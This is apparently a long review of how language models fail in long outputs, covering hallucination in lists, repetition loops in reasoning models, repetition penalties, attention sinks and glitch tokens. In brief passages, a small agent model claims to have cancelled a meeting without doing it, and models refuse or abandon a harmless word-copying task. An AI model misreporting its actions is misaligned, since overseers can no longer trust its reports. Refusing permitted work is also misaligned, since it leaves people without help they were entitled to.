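Random sampling is a common way to reduce repetition. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, its lists became less repetitive but contained more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. *Top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most probable tokens, had the same effect.

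Raising the temperature is often worse for users if it replaces loops with invented entries, because they can easily see that a list repeating four names is broken, but an invented entry looks like the true ones around it. A developer who measured only loops would record higher temperatures as an improvement.

Ivgi and colleagues also tried to get models to stop when they ran out of facts. They gave base models three example lists, such as one of the two moons of Mars, that each ended after the last true item and were followed by a different topic. Pythia and OLMo models abstained only slightly more often than before, and still gave more than seven hallucinations per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 changed topic much more often, but the hallucinated share of their output still rose with model size.

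Ivgi and colleagues found another loop when they read the outputs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It usually wrote a list of five items, often with repeats, and then wrote the same list again and again. This had made the model seem remarkably good at changing topic after a few items. It may have copied the length of the last example in the prompt, the vegetables in a Greek salad, which also had five items.

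When instruction-tuned models were also asked to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them hallucinated more than they did without that request.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception in the main experiment. It often ended its response early or changed topic, so it gave fewer correct answers, repetitions and hallucinations than its base version. But a slightly larger share of the facts it did give were hallucinated. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training can make models abstain by default, and it means that models need not keep shifting from repetition to hallucination as they improve.

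### One list of planets

The same categories also appear within a single output, in reverse order. A model writing a long list usually gives correct answers first, then hallucinations, then repetitions.

In one example, the prompt introduced a list of 25 planets in our solar system. The model first listed the eight planets in the right order, from Mercury to Neptune. It then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which the labelling rule counts as hallucinations. It filled the remaining 12 places by repeating the last four of these names in varying order. After item 25, it repeated the prompt and the same list over and over.

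The five "hallucinated" planets are real objects that astronomers once called planets, so although they are wrong answers, they are about the best wrong ones available. The model also didn't repeat a name until it ran out of new ones. If it had drawn 13 times at random from these 13 names, the chance of no repeats would have been $13!/13^{13}$, or about 1 in 50,000.

Longer prose has an intermediate stage that Ivgi and colleagues call *degenerate text*, in which the model produces patterned or reworded material but doesn't yet copy itself exactly. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly true statements, then invented names for her parents and brothers. It next listed her films again in slightly different words, and finally repeated whole passages exactly.

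The labels are less reliable for biographies than for lists. The checker marked "The Orphanage is a film" as correct the first time and as a hallucination later. It also marked several reworded repeats as new correct facts, which makes repetition appear to start later than it did.

To test the order statistically, Ivgi and colleagues gave each item a value $f_i$ (3 for correct, 2 for hallucinated, 1 for repeated) and computed

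$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbb{1}[f_{i+1}\ge f_i].$$

For every model and dataset tested, the real lists scored higher than the average of 1,000 random reorderings of each list, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$.

This test is weaker than the p-values suggest. As printed, the formula counts neighbouring pairs in which the value stays the same or rises, although the value is supposed to fall. The planet list still scores 22 out of 24 because it has long runs of one label and only two drops. Either the inequality is a misprint or the test mostly detects clustering.

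The labelling rule also guarantees part of the result, because a repetition can only come after an item's first appearance. Repetitions would tend to come late even if a model picked names at random. With 13 names to pick from, the second item would be a repeat 8% of the time and the 25th 85% of the time. The rule doesn't force correct answers to come before hallucinations, so their order is more informative.

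### Separate states or a gradual decline?

Ivgi and colleagues call the change within one output a phase shift in their introduction, but a continuous process in their later analysis. For that analysis, they divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. This ratio was typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia biographies. It fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in the weaker models' output, and declined more slowly in the stronger models' output.

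The smooth curves don't rule out an abrupt change, because this measure would probably decline gradually either way. Suppose the first 150 tokens of a text score 0.75, and the text only repeats itself after that. The score is about 0.56 at 200 tokens and 0.38 at 300, because the measure still includes the part before the repetition. Averaging over many biographies, whose loops begin at different points, smooths the curve further.

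The boundary between correct and hallucinated answers looks artificial. When a model listing the planets writes "Pluto" after "Neptune", it is still adding the next most plausible name. Astronomers decide whether Pluto counts as a planet, and the model need not be in a different state when it writes a wrong name. Loops are a better candidate for a separate state, since the model has stopped adding new items.

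Work on newer models gives mixed evidence about whether hallucination persists once it starts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked long factual answers claim by claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and about 50%. Errors were rarer in the larger model but more likely to cluster.

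Mistakes can also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one mistake causes others by changing a fact in the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The share of correct facts in the next sentence fell by only 0.5 percentage points, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate than before.

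The same experiments support the idea that models hallucinate when they run out of facts. When GPT-4o wrote biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of its facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. The amount of preceding text did not cause the drop, since a section on the person's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life. But 400 words on one topic were less accurate than 400 words divided between two topics (86.0% against 88.3% for early life and career). The shift from correct to false statements therefore also occurs in a much stronger model, although these short biographies are not evidence about whether it loops.

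Chakrabarti argues that this decline is worse in larger models. The table shows the estimated share of unsupported claims at the start and end of Qwen3 responses on one set of questions. The end values are calculated from the published starting values and relative increases.

| Parameters | Start | Relative increase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
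| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

The relative increase in errors is largest for the largest model, mainly because it starts with so few. In percentage points, the increase is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model (about 23 points), and the largest model is still the most accurate at the end. These figures support a gradual decline within responses, but not the abstract's claim that bigger models are less reliable.

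### Size and invention in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 25-item lists with models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer tests do use questions about things that don't exist, and larger models don't consistently make up more answers to them.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 assistants with questions about invented species, medicines, businesses and products. Llama 3.1 treated 13% of them as real at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion. Llama 3.3, a later 70-billion-parameter model, treated 41% as real, so a difference in training mattered more than a large difference in size. Mistral 7B treated 86% as real.

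For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones. Averaged over their eight combinations of question type and concept type, the share of invented answers in the Qwen3 family fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B invented answers more often than Llama 3.1 8B, but given what Bang and colleagues found, the difference in version could explain much of that gap.

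Two models with about the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they invent answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined to answer more often. Frequent abstention also has a drawback, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both left about half of the benchmark's questions unanswered.

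The broadest comparison of failure types comes from Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*. They gave 17 open models, released from 2023 to 2026, 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others for a software package that does not exist. The models produced ungrounded answers to 54% of the requests, and these answers fell into four kinds:

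| Kind of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Confident invention, with no warning | 66% |
| A warning, followed by the invented code anyway | 19% |
| A solution to a different task | 13% |
| Repeated text, placeholders or no answer | 1.5% |

The shares are approximate because the automatic judge and a human agreed on the kind of failure in only 67% of the cases compared. Repetition was still clearly rare, including in the small models. Most of the last group came from two reasoning models that used up their token budget before answering. Dasu and colleagues describe those responses as long, coherent deliberation rather than loops.

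Larger models did better in this test, but mostly on the impossible tasks. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gave ungrounded answers to 84% of those tasks, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For packages and other software features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. One request named a fictional package, dotenv-vault-lite. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, replied with installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Anyone who followed such instructions could install malicious code, because attackers can register package names that models tend to invent.

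Repetition still seems to be more common in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The models often repeated a call that had just failed, though this tendency weakened with size in every family tested, up to 1.7 billion parameters. The most common error at the small end, however, was writing ordinary text where a tool call was needed. A 0.5-billion-parameter model did this in 18% of its actions, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

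The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Jung and Gonen found that they invented more than most ordinary models did. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated on 6% to 21% of questions about the state of a computer terminal, compared with 26% to 57% for standard models. The tasks are quite different, since the terminal questions test how well a model tracks a situation, while Jung and Gonen's invented names test whether it recognises that it has no information. When the right answer was that nobody could tell, even GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, gave a definite answer about a quarter of the time.

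The wording of the question also affects how often a model invents an answer. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, whether their invented terms existed, it wrongly accepted 6% of them. When they asked what the terms meant, which assumes that the terms exist, it invented an answer for 42%. A prompt that announces 25 planets also contains a false assumption, which probably caused some of the invented answers that Ivgi and colleagues measured.

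## Repetition loops in reasoning models

Loops also occur when a prompt is clean, complete and answerable but the problem is too hard for the model. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working often runs to thousands of tokens and may include false starts, checks and second attempts. To study loops in this setting, researchers compare easy problems with hard ones instead of clean prompts with corrupted ones.

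### Why a loop sustains itself

Once a language model has written a phrase, it becomes more likely to write it again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues published an early demonstration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, and it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. The model was decoding with *beam search*, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. They also measured the probability of a repeated phrase and found that it rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases, even randomly chosen ones.

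In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement by giving a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. It rose faster for ordinary sentences than for strings of random tokens. Greedy decoding always picks probable tokens, so it produces the kind of text that is most likely to loop. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1.

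Repetition also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes tests of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often the experimenters inserted the word "purple", the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

An invented example shows how this traps a model. Treat each sentence as a single token, and suppose that the probability of writing the same sentence again depends on how many copies there are already:

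| Copies so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another copy | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Suppose also that no other sentence ever has a probability above 0.20. Greedy decoding then repeats the sentence immediately and never stops. Random sampling at temperature 1 gets from one copy to five with probability $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.24$. If the probability of a repeat had stayed at 0.40, the chance of reaching five copies would be about 0.03. With a repeat probability of 0.95, the model writes another $0.95/0.05 = 19$ copies on average before it moves on. If the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that average to 361.

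Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but not why the first repetition is so likely (0.40 in the example). *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the standard training objective, which in its tests produced models that gave too much probability to repeats and common words. Newer work on reasoning models offers a more specific explanation.

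### Loops on competition maths

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, a difficult American maths contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

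| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| The same, 7 billion | 49% |
| The same, 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models are *distilled* from QwQ, meaning they learned from reasoning that QwQ wrote. If they had learned it perfectly, they would loop as rarely as QwQ does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

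The absolute rates depend on the counting rule. When a 10-gram appearing ten times counted as a loop, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers read were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly. Within each family, the smaller models still looped more.

Higher temperatures removed most of these loops. A model can also keep returning to the same ideas without repeating its exact words, and sampling seems to help less with that. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures how often models that failed an AIME 2025 problem had returned to a line of reasoning they had already found to be wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the rate was 52% with greedy decoding and 38% with top-p sampling.

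To measure the effect of difficulty, Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest. With greedy decoding, the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 13% of the easy problems and 51% of the hard ones. Hard problems require longer responses, which give a model more chances to start looping. But if the chance of starting a loop at each token were the same for easy and hard problems, the hard responses would have to be about five times as long to produce this gap, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

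The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems, so difficulty is not the only cause of looping. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the limit.

### How learning errors start a loop

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take a step back with probability $p$, for instance by restating a known fact. Otherwise they take the correct next step, which is one of $n$ equally common steps, depending on the problem. A student that cannot tell which of the $n$ is correct minimises its training loss by predicting

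$$q_{\text{back}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{each forward step}} = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

This is the optimal constant solution of Kang and colleagues, applied to one step of reasoning. Greedy decoding steps back whenever $p > (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$, this happens with as few as three candidate steps, even though the examples move forward 70% of the time. Stepping back returns the student to the same choice, and it steps back again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

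They tested the idea on small transformers that had to navigate a network of points. Five branches led outwards from a central point, and only one reached the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared. This is better evidence about difficulty than the AIME comparison, because only the difficulty of the task changed.

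Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop but does not correct its wrong probabilities. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its responses were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. On real problems, the OpenThinker3 models also rarely loop at high temperatures, but they still write much longer responses than QwQ.

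Loops can also arise when no choice is hard. In another version of the network task, the training walks took the five branches equally often. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.25 for one branch instead of 0.20, and it tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the centre. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of tests. Because the errors were small, sampling at any of the positive temperatures tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the responses were not longer than they should be. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches also removed the loops, even with greedy decoding.

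Two responses from the smallest OpenThinker3 model seem to show these mechanisms. On a problem about arranging twelve letters into two-letter words, it counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and had both the student and QwQ continue it. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of QwQ's did. In 50 further continuations at temperature 0.7, an automatic judge found a useful insight in 1 of the student's and 34 of QwQ's. The text they continued was already repetitive, so QwQ's success also shows that a capable model can avoid continuing repetition in its context. On the other problem, the student repeatedly restarted its analysis and made the same mistake each time. Two examples can't establish how often either mechanism operates in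 real models, where the possible next steps are much harder to list.

Self-reinforcement then makes the loop harder to leave. When one in a thousand training walks was an endless loop, the small model's probability of stepping back rose towards 1 as it repeated the loop. Without those looping walks, the probability stayed about constant. A few repetitive documents in a real model's training data might have the same effect.

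### How far difficulty resembles damage

A hard competition problem can leave a model as unsure how to continue as a corrupted prompt does, even though its text is clean, complete and in a familiar format. Scrambled characters hide the information that would point to a good next step, while in a hard problem the information is there but the model cannot work out what it implies. In both cases, the model may fall back on a continuation that fits almost any context, such as repeating earlier text.

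Loops on hard problems, however, develop differently from loops on meaningless input. A model given a hard problem often does some correct work before it loops, and the loop is usually about the problem. The loops of lion emoji and Korean syllables that Eshra and colleagues recorded were unrelated to any task. A problem's difficulty also depends on the model, as QwQ's continuations show, whereas a meaningless string has no solution for a better model to find.

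Some models may simply be prone to loops. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its AIME responses and fell into extreme repetition on all 200 of the meaningless strings that Eshra and colleagues gave it. But many of its AIME loops came after it had solved the problem, so looping on both is weak evidence that difficulty and gibberish cause loops in the same way. A better test would be to corrupt the same maths problems to different degrees and compare the resulting loops with those on harder, uncorrupted problems.

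### Numerical and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 problems, of seven kinds, designed to cause loops. Some are long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others are logic puzzles or planning tasks. In a *numerical loop*, the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any correct answer requires. In a *statement loop*, it repeats whole sentences.

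The two kinds occur in different models. The table shows rates at temperature 0.6 for the open models and at the provider's default settings for Claude.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| The same, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| The same, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
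| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In the table, statement loops become rarer with size in both the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, while numerical loops show no such trend and even increase in Qwen3. Combining the two types hides the decline in statement loops. AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so the loops there are presumably mostly statement loops, which may reconcile the two findings.

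Numerical loops seem to start because the calculation produces repetitive text, such as a run of zeros, which then reinforces itself. Statement loops usually follow an impasse. Before the wording repeats, the model restates the same few points in many sentences that begin with words like "But" and "Wait". Some alarms use this burst of reflection words to predict a loop. Duan and colleagues also found that the model paid unusually high attention to these words just before a loop, and they conclude that this attention drives the loop. This finding doesn't establish that, because a model stuck for some other reason would probably also write "Wait" more often.

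Once the wording repeats, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops to nearly zero, and its activations become almost identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues argue that the loop persists because the model attends mainly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, so when the recent tokens are all repeats, it draws mostly on those.

Duan and colleagues describe the start of a loop as an abrupt change of state, while Pipis and colleagues saw the model's confidence build gradually as the repetition went on. Part of the disagreement may come from where each group places the start. Duan and colleagues mark it at the first repeated wording, by which time the model has often been repeating the same ideas for a while. Either way, a fully developed loop may well be a state that is hard to leave.

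### Editing single neurons

Long factual lists, which made the older models of Ivgi and colleagues repeat themselves, also cause loops in Google's Gemma 4 models from 2026. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, distinguish three types:

- In a *tight loop*, the model repeats a short phrase exactly.
- In a *soft loop*, it continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for every item.
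- In a *doom loop*, it keeps correcting itself about a fact that it cannot recall, often in new words each time.

When asked to list all 88 constellations in alphabetical order, the smallest model, E2B, skipped so many names that it reached Virgo, near the end of the alphabet, at number 47. It then filled the remaining 41 places with Volans.

Lazaridis and colleagues looked for *neurons*, single units within a layer, that push the model towards such loops. Reversing the effect of one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from 128 responses, but these were responses to the same prompts they had used to choose the neuron. In 96 responses to other prompts, the edit prevented five of the six original loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. It also reduced the number of responses that reached a natural end from 90 to 81.

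Larger edits did better on the new prompts:

| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops before (of 96) | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons changed | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons switched off | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 groups of neurons ("experts") switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit worked better than all five random edits of the same size, with and without reasoning. In the 26B model, random edits worked about as well as the chosen one. The two-neuron edit made E2B's lists less complete. All the loops in this test came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the edits would help on different tasks.

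The search also did not find neurons that control loops in general. The neurons that seemed most important in one loop were mostly different from those in another, even when the prompt was the same. The neuron in E2B has almost no effect on any single token, and its influence apparently builds up over hundreds of tokens.

Editing neurons also cannot give a model a fact it lacks. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 31B model a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on three difficult lists. The edit cut tight and soft loops from 26 to 12 of 48 responses, but the number of responses in which the model was still correcting itself at the limit rose from 6 to 26. Similarly, training a small Qwen model to avoid the tokens that begin a loop removed the repetition from all 181 responses that had looped, but 113 of them still ran to the token limit.

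### What repetition penalties break

The usual remedy is a *repetition penalty*, which makes every token that has already appeared less likely to appear again. A model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the penalty divides the positive scores of repeated tokens by a fixed number and multiplies their negative scores by it. Suppose the correct next token has a score of 10 and has already appeared, while a wrong token has a score of 8 and has not. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the 10 to 8.7, so the correct token is still more likely. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 7.7, which makes the wrong token more likely.

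Something like this happened when Lazaridis and colleagues had E4B write a long Rust program with a penalty of 1.30. At least 20 of 30 programs degenerated into invented code. For example, after using the real command `writeln!` several times, the model switched to the nonexistent `writable!`. The penalty also damaged refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". In effect, it replaced loops with garbled text. The 31B model wrote all 30 programs cleanly at the same setting, and a penalty of 1.15 did no visible harm to either model's code, though this test used a single prompt.

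A mild penalty doesn't reliably prevent loops either. Duan and colleagues applied one of 1.1 to all their open models and still recorded the loops in the table above. One reason may be that the penalty stays the same however often a token has appeared, while self-reinforcement grows with each copy. A *frequency penalty* does grow with the count, but Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that in a long response it gradually rules out common tokens that any text needs. QwQ then repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then repeated another.

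Ginart and colleagues instead penalise tokens that would continue a sequence the model has recently written, using a method from file compression. With this penalty, the open reasoning models they tested could decode greedily without getting stuck in repetition or losing accuracy. The penalty might interfere with requests for deliberate repetition, such as writing a letter 100 times. It also acts only on repeated sequences, so it would probably not stop a doom loop in which the same doubt recurs in new words.

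## Long runs of one word and tokens rarely seen in training

When asked to write one word many times, some models do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text, a failure called *repeated-token divergence*. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Llama 1, a 2023 model from Meta. In one, the model moved from "poem" to "poetry" and "rhymes", then kept repeating "rhyming". In the other, it wrote about the industrialisation of the United States and kept repeating the same few sentences. Some of the text models produce after such prompts comes from their training data.

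### How a repeated word passes for the first token

"Poem" is an ordinary word, so the explanation must involve how many times it is repeated. Yona and colleagues traced the failure to how models recognise the first token of a text.

An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Most models learn to put much of this weight on the first token, which is called an *attention sink*. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) found that in 92% of Llama-3.2-3B's heads, the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

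To create a sink, the model needs some sign of which token came first. What a head passes on to token $i$ is built from a weighted average of the contents $v_j$ of the tokens up to that point:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output $y_1$ equals its own value vector $v_1$. Later tokens normally get a mixture of value vectors. In Llama 2, first-layer heads attend more to other tokens than to the current one, which makes the first token's output differ more from later ones. When a token's output is unmixed, one or two *sink neurons* in the second layer add very large values to its activations. These large activations cause later layers to attend more to that token.

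In a long run of one word, unmixed contents no longer identify the first token, because all the copies have the same contents in the first layer and their average is the same as a single copy. Only the text before the run changes this average, and its influence shrinks as the run grows. If a head spread its attention equally over 10 instruction tokens and $n$ copies, the instruction would supply $10/(10+n)$ of the average, or 17% with 50 copies and 1% with 1,000. Position information doesn't help, because in these models it affects the attention weights and not the contents.

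Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the same word with no text before it. The sink neurons then respond to the copies as well. This happened at about 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

To check that the same neurons produce the large activations on the first token and on the repeated words, the researchers set those neurons' output to zero. The activations shrank in both places in all four models. This is good evidence about where the false sinks come from, but it doesn't show that they cause the unrelated text. The evidence for that is a patch that leaves the first token alone and holds a sink neuron at an ordinary value everywhere else. In a printed example, the patched model kept repeating "company" as asked, but the researchers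 don't report how often the patch works. With the patch, scores on five standard benchmarks changed little, although Mistral's fell slightly on all five.

Kiya and colleagues made an ordinary token resemble a first token by forcing the 16th token of normal passages to attend only to itself. The share of heads in which it was a sink rose from about 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. They also gave models 64 copies of one token with nothing in front. Llama-3.2-3B then had large activations at every position, and putting a different token near the start removed them from that position on. Hundreds of copies are therefore necessary only when other text comes first. The pattern of activations was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral and a small Pythia model it depended on which tokens were used. *Attention Needs to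 Focus* (2026) similarly reports that every position of a repeated-token input behaved like a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

Exact repetition isn't always necessary or sufficient to produce an attention sink. In Llama 2, the two words "elements description" produce very large activations when nothing comes before them, because the attention head that should tell them apart treats them as the same kind of token. Repeating "dust" produced no sink. Yona and colleagues also found that the details of the first layer were specific to Llama 2, so other models must detect the first token somewhat differently.

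The convergence proof suggests how a false sink could lead to unrelated text. If the model's state after 1,000 copies of "poem" is nearly the same as for a text that consists only of "poem", the instruction has almost no remaining effect, and many different texts could plausibly follow. The model would then fall back on a default because it has lost information, even though the prompt is legible. This is a conjecture, because the proof concerns the limit of an endless run, and the published measurements of convergence cover only the first layer of Llama 2, with up to 500 copies.

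### Copying one word up to 10,000 times

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 study of 18 models by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, includes the broadest test of commercial models on repeated words. Their employer, Chroma, sells a database that retrieves relevant passages for a model to read, so it benefits from evidence that long inputs cause problems. The researchers published their code, so others can check the results.

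The models had to copy a sequence exactly, such as "apple" repeated many times with a single "apples" somewhere in it. The test used seven word pairs and sequences of 25 to 10,000 words. Each pair appeared in 1,090 combinations of sequence length and position of the different word, for up to 7,630 prompts per model. The models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off or at its minimum, and could write up to twice as many tokens as the prompt contained.

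Copies became less accurate with length in every model. The odd word was most likely to be in the right place when it came early in the sequence. Hong and colleagues left out responses that didn't attempt the task, and report how common these were in four models:

| Model | No attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.29% | A content filter stopped the output |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.21% | Mostly unclear, though some long inputs led to unrelated text |
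| Claude Opus 4 | 2.89% | Refusals, or comments on the odd word |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.55% | A stock refusal, usually from about 2,500 words |

In the study's main tests, which asked models to find a fact in a long document, only 69 of 194,480 calls (0.035%) ended without an attempt, so long inputs alone rarely cause refusals. GPT-4.1 replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which looks like a trained default. Opus 4 said in one case that the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text, and in another that the odd word was an error that made a perfect copy impossible.

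Among the responses that did attempt the task, the errors differed between model families:

- Claude models often wrote the repeated word until they reached the token limit.
- GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words when the input had 50 to 250, about the right number at 500, and too few beyond that. GPT-4.1 mini sometimes wrote "Golden Golden", which was not in its input.
- Gemini models began to add words of their own at around 500 to 750 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most erratic, once wrote "orange" three times and continued with what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California.
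- Qwen3-8B began to produce unrelated text at around 5,000 words. In one response it announced that it needed a break and might go to the beach, then repeated this in a loop.

The study shows these errors in charts and examples but gives no overall rates, so the table covers only some of the failures. It also does not explain how the errors arise.

In small open models, repeated phrases reinforce themselves, which would explain the responses that ran to the token limit. The convergence result, also from small open models, would explain the miscounting, because a model cannot stop at the right count if its state is almost the same after 5,000 copies as after 5,001. False sinks might explain the added words, which began at lengths comparable to those that produced sinks in the open models. But nobody has looked inside the commercial models for sinks, and a few similar lengths are weak evidence.

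Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies repeated words in the input, but focuses on how they affect the retrieval of information. A rerun might well give different results, because some newer models have weaker sinks by design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets a head output nothing, so spare attention no longer has to go anywhere. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models as examples of efforts to reduce sinks. If false sinks cause the departures, models without sinks should copy "apple" for longer before adding anything else, although they might still lose count.

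### Tokens the model has hardly seen

A *glitch token* is a token that the model has hardly ever seen in training, and a single one can disrupt a response. Such tokens exist because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is frequent enough in the vocabulary text can get its own token. If the string is rare in the training text, for instance because the developers filtered out a spam site, the model never properly learns what the token stands for.

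Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, gave a sensible answer when asked about the game studio Nitrome. When the question instead contained "TheNitrome", which is a single token in its vocabulary, the model wrote about curry dishes.

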